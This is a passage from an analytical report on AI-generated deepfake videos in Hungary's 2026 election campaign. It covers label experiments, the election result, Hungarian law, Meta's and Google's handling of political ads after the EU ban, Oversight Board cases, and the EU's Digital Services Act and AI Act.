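Clark and Lewandowsky acknowledge another possible explanation, that some participants may have simply answered according to the story, since Carter was fictional and the video was fake within the fiction. Spearing, Norgard and colleagues later showed 1,250 people in Britain a deepfake in which a supposed witness accuses a local politician of a hit-and-run (*Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings*, 2026). A warning again reduced the video's influence without eliminating it. The larger sample makes a chance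 result unlikely, but this politician was fictional too.

The Hungarian labels were probably weaker than these warnings, because participants read the warnings in full before the video began, while Facebook users had to notice a small tag or open a caption. But Hungarian voters had been hearing about Magyar for over a year, and participants knew almost nothing else about Carter, so a single video should have changed the voters' minds less. The experiments are most relevant to the videos of the pension speech and the cardboard figure, which were realistic, and have little bearing on the bathtub video.

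### Why the defeat doesn't settle it

Two days before the election, Demény and colleagues wrote that their survey had confirmed a "massive" impact. In a study published that July, after Fidesz had lost, Political Capital (2026) concluded that AI-based fearmongering had hardly worked on anyone except the party's core voters. The two statements are compatible if the first refers to how many people noticed the videos and the second to how many changed their minds. Political Capital did not measure the effect on votes in either case.

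The public's rejection of AI in politics is a weaker explanation for the failure than it looks, though Krekó and colleagues begin with it. Most of Tisza's supporters were not going to vote for Fidesz anyway, so their disapproval lost it few votes, and many Fidesz supporters thought Tisza was the worse offender. People can also take in a message while disliking the method used to deliver it.

Their other reasons are stronger. Magyar was the first challenger who could answer Viktor Orbán's claims directly and whom more voters trusted. He had the audience to do it, since his fifty most popular Facebook posts drew 4.8 million interactions, compared with 2.8 million for Orbán's top fifty. Tisza, journalists and experts also warned voters in advance to expect smears. Tisza campaigned on health care, education and corruption, while Fidesz talked about war.

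Opinion polls support the view that Fidesz's messages mostly reached people who already agreed with them. Political Capital's *Fidesz's political myths have lost their appeal* reports that 56 percent of Fidesz voters, but only 25 percent of undecided voters, believed that foreign governments and international organisations controlled the opposition, the accusation made in the von der Leyen videos. But Fidesz spread the same accusation through billboards, speeches and friendly media, so the poll does not measure the effect of the videos alone.

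The election result also doesn't show whether the videos affected the vote. In June 2025, before the autumn videos came out, 53 percent of voters already considered Magyar suited to be prime minister, compared with 44 percent for Viktor Orbán. Fidesz went on to win 36.3 percent of the party-list votes cast inside Hungary, to Tisza's 55.8 percent. Without the videos, it might have won 34 percent or 38 percent, and it would have lost in both cases. To measure the videos' effect, researchers would have needed to compare similar voters who had and had not seen them, ideally after choosing at random who would see them. If Political Capital is right that the videos strengthened the loyalty of Fidesz's core voters, they may have kept some of those voters from leaving, even though the party lost heavily.

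## What did Hungarian law, the platforms and the European Union do?

On 29 October 2025, the day after Balázs Orbán posted the pension video, Magyar announced a criminal complaint accusing him of creating and publishing a defamatory fake recording. Komuves reported that day that the video had no AI label, but Political Capital's study leaves open whether it had one.

As Demény and colleagues explain, Hungarian law did not require anyone to label AI-generated content. It did require broadcasters and other media service providers to inform the public accurately. Public television may therefore have been at fault for presenting NEM's mock interview as real, but NEM was free to publish it without a label.

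Under Hungarian law, liability depends on what a person did, not on the tool they used. Section 226/A of the Criminal Code nevertheless fits deepfakes closely, because it makes it a crime to produce a false sound or video recording in order to damage someone's reputation. Section 226/B covers making such a recording public. The Civil Code protects personal dignity, so Magyar could also have sued.

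The pension video was certainly a false recording, and Balázs Orbán posted it under his own name. It is less certain that a court would find it damaged Magyar's reputation in the legal sense, because wanting to tax pensions is unpopular but not dishonourable. The altered video of the cardboard figure looks like a stronger case, since it showed Magyar behaving violently at a real event. Gábor Polyák told Reuters that civil and criminal law protected people against defamatory fake videos, but that the courts had not yet tested this.

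Magyar seems to have gone ahead with a criminal complaint. Mérték Médiaelemző Műhely lists him and the independent member of parliament Ákos Hadházy among those who filed complaints over AI content, but does not say which videos they complained about. No decision by the police or prosecutors on the pension video appears to be public. Demény and colleagues consider these remedies too slow for an election campaign, because a conviction would have come long after most viewers had seen the video.

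According to Mérték, a Hungarian court ruled after the election that investigators must also examine whether it was a criminal misuse of entrusted funds to finance government campaigns that spread plainly false claims or smeared political opponents. Because the ruling concerns state money, it would matter for NEM's videos only if investigators found that the state had paid for them.

### Advertising after the ban

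An EU regulation on the transparency and targeting of political advertising took full effect on 10 October 2025. Google and Meta chose to stop running political ads in the EU rather than comply. Google completed its withdrawal on 22 September and Meta on 6 October, according to *The Enforcement Gap* (Voltsichina, Molnár et al., 2026), a study by the campaign group Alliance4Europe and Political Capital.

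An effective ban would have hurt Fidesz's side far more than its opponents. Government-affiliated advertisers accounted for 87 percent of the 4.1 billion forints (about 10.6 million euros) spent on political ads on the two companies' platforms in Hungary in the first nine months of 2025, according to EDMO's *The Houdini Ads* (2025). They had time to prepare, since Meta had announced its decision in July. According to Mérték, Hungarian advertisers spent 1.3 billion forints on political ads on Meta's platforms in September, including 350 million in the last seven days.

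After Meta stopped accepting political advertising, NEM still ran its cartoon, straitjacket, conscription, von der Leyen and Santa videos there as paid ads. Meta's method of classifying ads made this easier. Liberties (2026), a European civil liberties network, found that Meta usually classified ads by their content rather than by who placed them. Software that searches for political content can easily miss a political ad that is presented as a fairy tale or features Santa. If Meta had classified ads by advertiser, it could have refused all of NEM's ads in a single decision, because NEM's work was entirely political.

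Meta often classified ads as political too late to make a difference. The Santa ads ran from 23 December to 1 January, and Meta classified them as political only after they had ended. In February 2026 NEM ran 15 versions of the video in which von der Leyen telephones Magyar. Meta eventually classified all 15 as political, but by then several had reached more than 400,000 accounts each.

Political Capital, which carried out the *Houdini Ads* study, thought that some pro-government advertisers were testing the filters and designing ads to get past them. The institute later found 457 political ads on Meta's platforms in January and February 2026, 456 of them from advertisers linked to Fidesz, according to a summary by the Resilient Media for Democracy Observatory (2026). That count includes ads without any AI, and it covers only the ads that researchers found.

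The ban still hurt Fidesz somewhat. Mérték reports that the audience for Balázs Németh's talk show collapsed and that Alexandra Szentkirályi's reach fell, while Viktor Orbán and the best-known Megafon influencers largely kept theirs by posting a great deal. NEM may have done better than Németh because a short AI video was easier to pass off as non-political than a party spokesman's hour-long talk show.

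The public also lost information about what advertisers spent on political ads and whom they targeted, which advertisers had previously had to disclose. According to Liberties, an ad that Meta fails to recognise as political triggers no such disclosure, and Google took down its archive of political ads. This is probably why the estimates of NEM's spending after 6 October give only a minimum. Hungary could have enforced the EU regulation, but according to Mérték it had no designated authority to do so, and the government took advantage of this.

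### Removed and uploaded again

Voltsichina and colleagues tracked four Facebook pages that advertised AI videos in Bence Tuzson's constituency in early 2026. Nobody has identified the people behind the pages. The study gives the most detailed account of how Meta dealt with advertisers who ignored its ban, though it does not cover NEM.

One page, Kutyakalandok ("Dog Adventures"), promoted a small satirical party and attacked the local Tisza candidate. It ran 121 ads for five AI videos and had at least one ad active on each of 50 consecutive days. In 111 of 116 cases, a new ad with the same video appeared on the day the previous one ended or the day after. The page also ran up to 17 ads for one video at once, so removing one left the others in place. Meta's Ad Library gives only the first and last day of each ad, so some of the 116 may have expired rather than been removed. But Meta did repeatedly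 stop ads from this page, and none of the stoppages kept the page's ads offline for a day.

Meta also treated identical ads differently. On 6 February another page launched ten ads for a video in which a young father is conscripted and killed. Meta removed five within four days for violent content and left the other five running until 23 February. The operators then replaced the opening shot of a helicopter being brought down with an ultrasound scan. When Meta began removing the ads for being political, the operators went back to the original version, because no edit could get around that rule.

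Removed ads could also return on a new page. At the end of February Meta removed ten ads for a video about a soldier's widow. The video reappeared that day on a page created the day before, where it ran for more than three weeks and reached 76,831 accounts. The constituency had about 76,000 registered voters. Some of those accounts must have belonged to people who could not vote there, but the ad clearly reached a large part of the local electorate after Meta had judged the video unacceptable.

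NEM's 30 ads for its own conscription video could have served the same purpose as the 17 on Kutyakalandok. They could also have been ordinary marketing, because advertisers often run many versions of an ad to see which does best.

Meta nevertheless responded to reports much better than Google did. Political Capital reported 1,739 items to Meta during the campaign, and Meta removed 73 percent of them, usually within a day. It removed 61 percent of the reported ads. Google received 15 reports, all about ads for a government petition, and neither replied nor removed anything. The comparison is fair despite the small number of reports to Google, because Meta had removed practically the same ads.

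However, Meta's removals did not mean that it was applying its rules on AI. Lakmusz reported three pages to Meta for publishing unlabelled AI videos of politicians and asked it to label the videos. Meta deleted two of the pages, did nothing about the third and labelled none of the videos.

### The Oversight Board case

Meta announced in 2024 that it would generally label deepfakes instead of removing them. It adds an "AI info" tag when it detects technical markers that some AI tools leave in a file, or when the person posting says they used AI. Meta can add a more prominent warning, but only if it sees a "particularly high risk" that the content will seriously mislead people about something of public importance.

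The Oversight Board had a chance to examine that threshold in case 2026-029-FB-UA, which concerned the eight-second video of Magyar that István Szakács, the influencer trained by Megafon, posted on 4 November 2025. Magyar appears exaggeratedly frustrated, and the caption says this explains why he was "raging" when he walked out of a television interview in 2024. According to the Board's *Board to Address AI-Generated Video of Politician Posted Before Hungarian Election* (2026), the post drew over 100,000 views and 3,000 reactions, nearly half of them laughing faces.

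Although 209 users reported the video, Meta sent only one of the reports for review. The review was automated and found no violation. No fact-checker had rated the video. The user whose report Meta had reviewed then appealed to the Board.

Meta told the Board that the video did not interfere with the political process and would not have merited a label even if its policy staff had seen it. Meta's reasons were that Szakács had posted the video "well in advance of a critical event, such as the April 2026 elections" and that it seemed to be a joke and was therefore unlikely to deceive people about anything important.

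The first reason is weak. The campaign was already under way in November, when NEM's videos were drawing millions of views, and voters remember some of what they saw five months earlier. The pension video also qualified for a label, although it appeared a week before this one, so distance from the vote cannot be enough to rule one out. The second reason is better, because the gestures were overdone and the voice was unconvincing.

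EFCSN explained that the video joked about the leak of personal data belonging to 200,000 Tisza activists and supporters, one of the main news stories that week, correcting the Board and Meta, which had described it as a comment on political robocalls in general. EFCSN also identified Szakács, whom the Board had described only as the administrator of a political page. The correction makes it harder to argue that the subject was unimportant. It does not show that the video seriously deceived anyone, since a politician might well be angry about such a leak.

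EFCSN therefore argued that Meta should label AI content whenever there was a reasonable risk of it misleading a significant part of the public, even if it was a joke or the next election was far off. Fact-checkers have to choose what to cover because each article takes work, but adding a label takes almost no effort, so Meta has no similar reason to label only the worst cases. EFCSN acknowledged the main difficulty, which is that no tool can yet reliably detect AI content. A lower threshold would help most with videos that users had already reported.

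WITNESS (2026), an organisation that works on video and human rights, doubted that labelling individual posts could solve the problem. In its comment to the Board, it argued that campaigns influence people through volume and repetition, even when each video is obviously artificial. This argument applies more to NEM's output than to Szakács's video. WITNESS also reported that about a third of the suspected deepfakes its experts analysed were authentic recordings, which is a reason for Meta to be careful about labelling videos based on complaints alone.

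The Board announced the case on 23 April 2026, eleven days after the election, and closed it on 12 May without a ruling. A panel had begun deliberating, but the user, Szakács, had deleted the post, so the Board could no longer review it. It is not known whether Szakács did this to avoid a ruling, but the outcome means that a publisher can end the Board's review of a video by taking it down once it has served its purpose.

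### A ruling on a similar deepfake

The Board dealt with much the same question on 17 September 2026. In November 2025, a Facebook user had posted a realistic video in which a Labour councillor in Scotland appears to say that refugees are welcome even if they commit rape. According to the Oversight Board's *Board to Examine AI Impersonation of British Politician* (2026), Meta again refused to label the video, saying that there was no election or crisis at the time, the post was satirical and few people had engaged with it.

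In *AI Video Faking UK Politician's Immigration Views* (2026), the Oversight Board ordered Meta to remove the video as hate speech against refugees. A majority added that, without the hate speech, the video should have stayed up with a "High Risk AI" label. One minority preferred the ordinary "AI info" label, and another would have removed the video as misinformation. In *Oversight Board says Meta's deepfake rules are fundamentally inadequate* (Constantin, 2026), the technology site The Next Web reports that the Board made nine recommendations across this case and another decided the same day.

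The majority's view counts against Meta's reasoning in the Hungarian case, but it does not settle whether Szakács's video needed a label. The councillor's video attributed to her an inflammatory opinion that she did not hold, whereas Szakács's video showed Magyar in a bad temper. The pension video is much closer to the councillor's, because it also showed someone stating a damaging political position that he had not expressed. The ruling does not change Meta's rules by itself. Meta has to remove the councillor's video, but it has 60 days to respond to the recommendations and does not have to adopt them.

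### The European Union

In a November 2025 resolution quoted by the Oversight Board, the European Parliament expressed concern about the "increasing use of unlabeled AI-generated political content in Hungary". The resolution put political pressure on the Hungarian government but placed no legal obligation on Fidesz or Meta.

The European Commission reacted in February 2026, after Viktor Orbán posted the video in which Ursula von der Leyen calls Magyar on a red telephone and tells him to send money to Ukraine, and he replies that he has to win the election first. The Commission criticised the misleading use of AI and urged Orbán to avoid deception, according to the OECD's *Hungarian PM Posts AI-Generated Deepfake Video, Prompting EU Warning*. The OECD's summary is AI-generated, so it is a poor guide to the Commission's exact words.

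The charge of deception fits NEM's unlabelled copy better than Viktor Orbán's own post. His caption called the scene "only the work of artificial intelligence", though it added that a bad decision on 12 April could make it real. Daily News Hungary reports that Magyar called the prime minister a "petty fraudster", announced legal proceedings and asked supporters to report the post to Meta. He also suggested that Viktor Orbán record an "original version" with Vladimir Putin.

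The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess the risks their services create, including risks to elections, and to take effective measures against them. These platforms must also let users report illegal content and must act on the reports. The Act largely leaves the choice of measures to the platform. A voluntary code includes commitments to detect deepfakes and warn users about them, but a platform can meet its legal duty in other ways.

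Voltsichina and colleagues believe that Meta, Google and TikTok may have broken these rules in Hungary by dealing with posts one at a time and missing the pattern. No regulator had confirmed their legal assessment when they published it. Their argument about Meta is based more on the repeated uploads than on the number of removals, which was fairly high.

The Commission is mainly responsible for enforcing these duties against the largest platforms. Hungary's media authority, the NMHH, coordinates the Act's application within the country. Mérték criticises the NMHH, saying it did nothing on its own initiative about obviously problematic AI content, although it had some room to act, even towards the platforms. In its post-election report, the NMHH (2026) says that Hungary's institutions and the EU's rules shape how far it can act.

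Under Article 50 of the AI Act, anyone who uses AI professionally to create a deepfake must clearly disclose that the content is artificial, no later than when a viewer first sees it. A notice at the end of a long caption would probably not meet this requirement. Publishers of evidently satirical or fictional work must still disclose the use of AI, but they can do so in a way that does not spoil the work.

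The pension speech and the cardboard figure would plainly need a label under Article 50. The bathtub video might not count as a deepfake, since the definition covers only content that a person could mistake for the real thing. NEM's interviews with invented people are harder to classify, because the definition also requires content to resemble existing people, places or events.

None of this bound Fidesz during the campaign, because under the timetable in force in April 2026, Article 50 was due to apply from 2 August 2026, almost four months after the election. Demény and colleagues point out that the AI Act regulates those who develop and use AI systems, while a company that merely distributes someone else's deepfake is accountable only under the Digital Services Act. Hungary has assigned market supervision under the AI Act to the NMHH.
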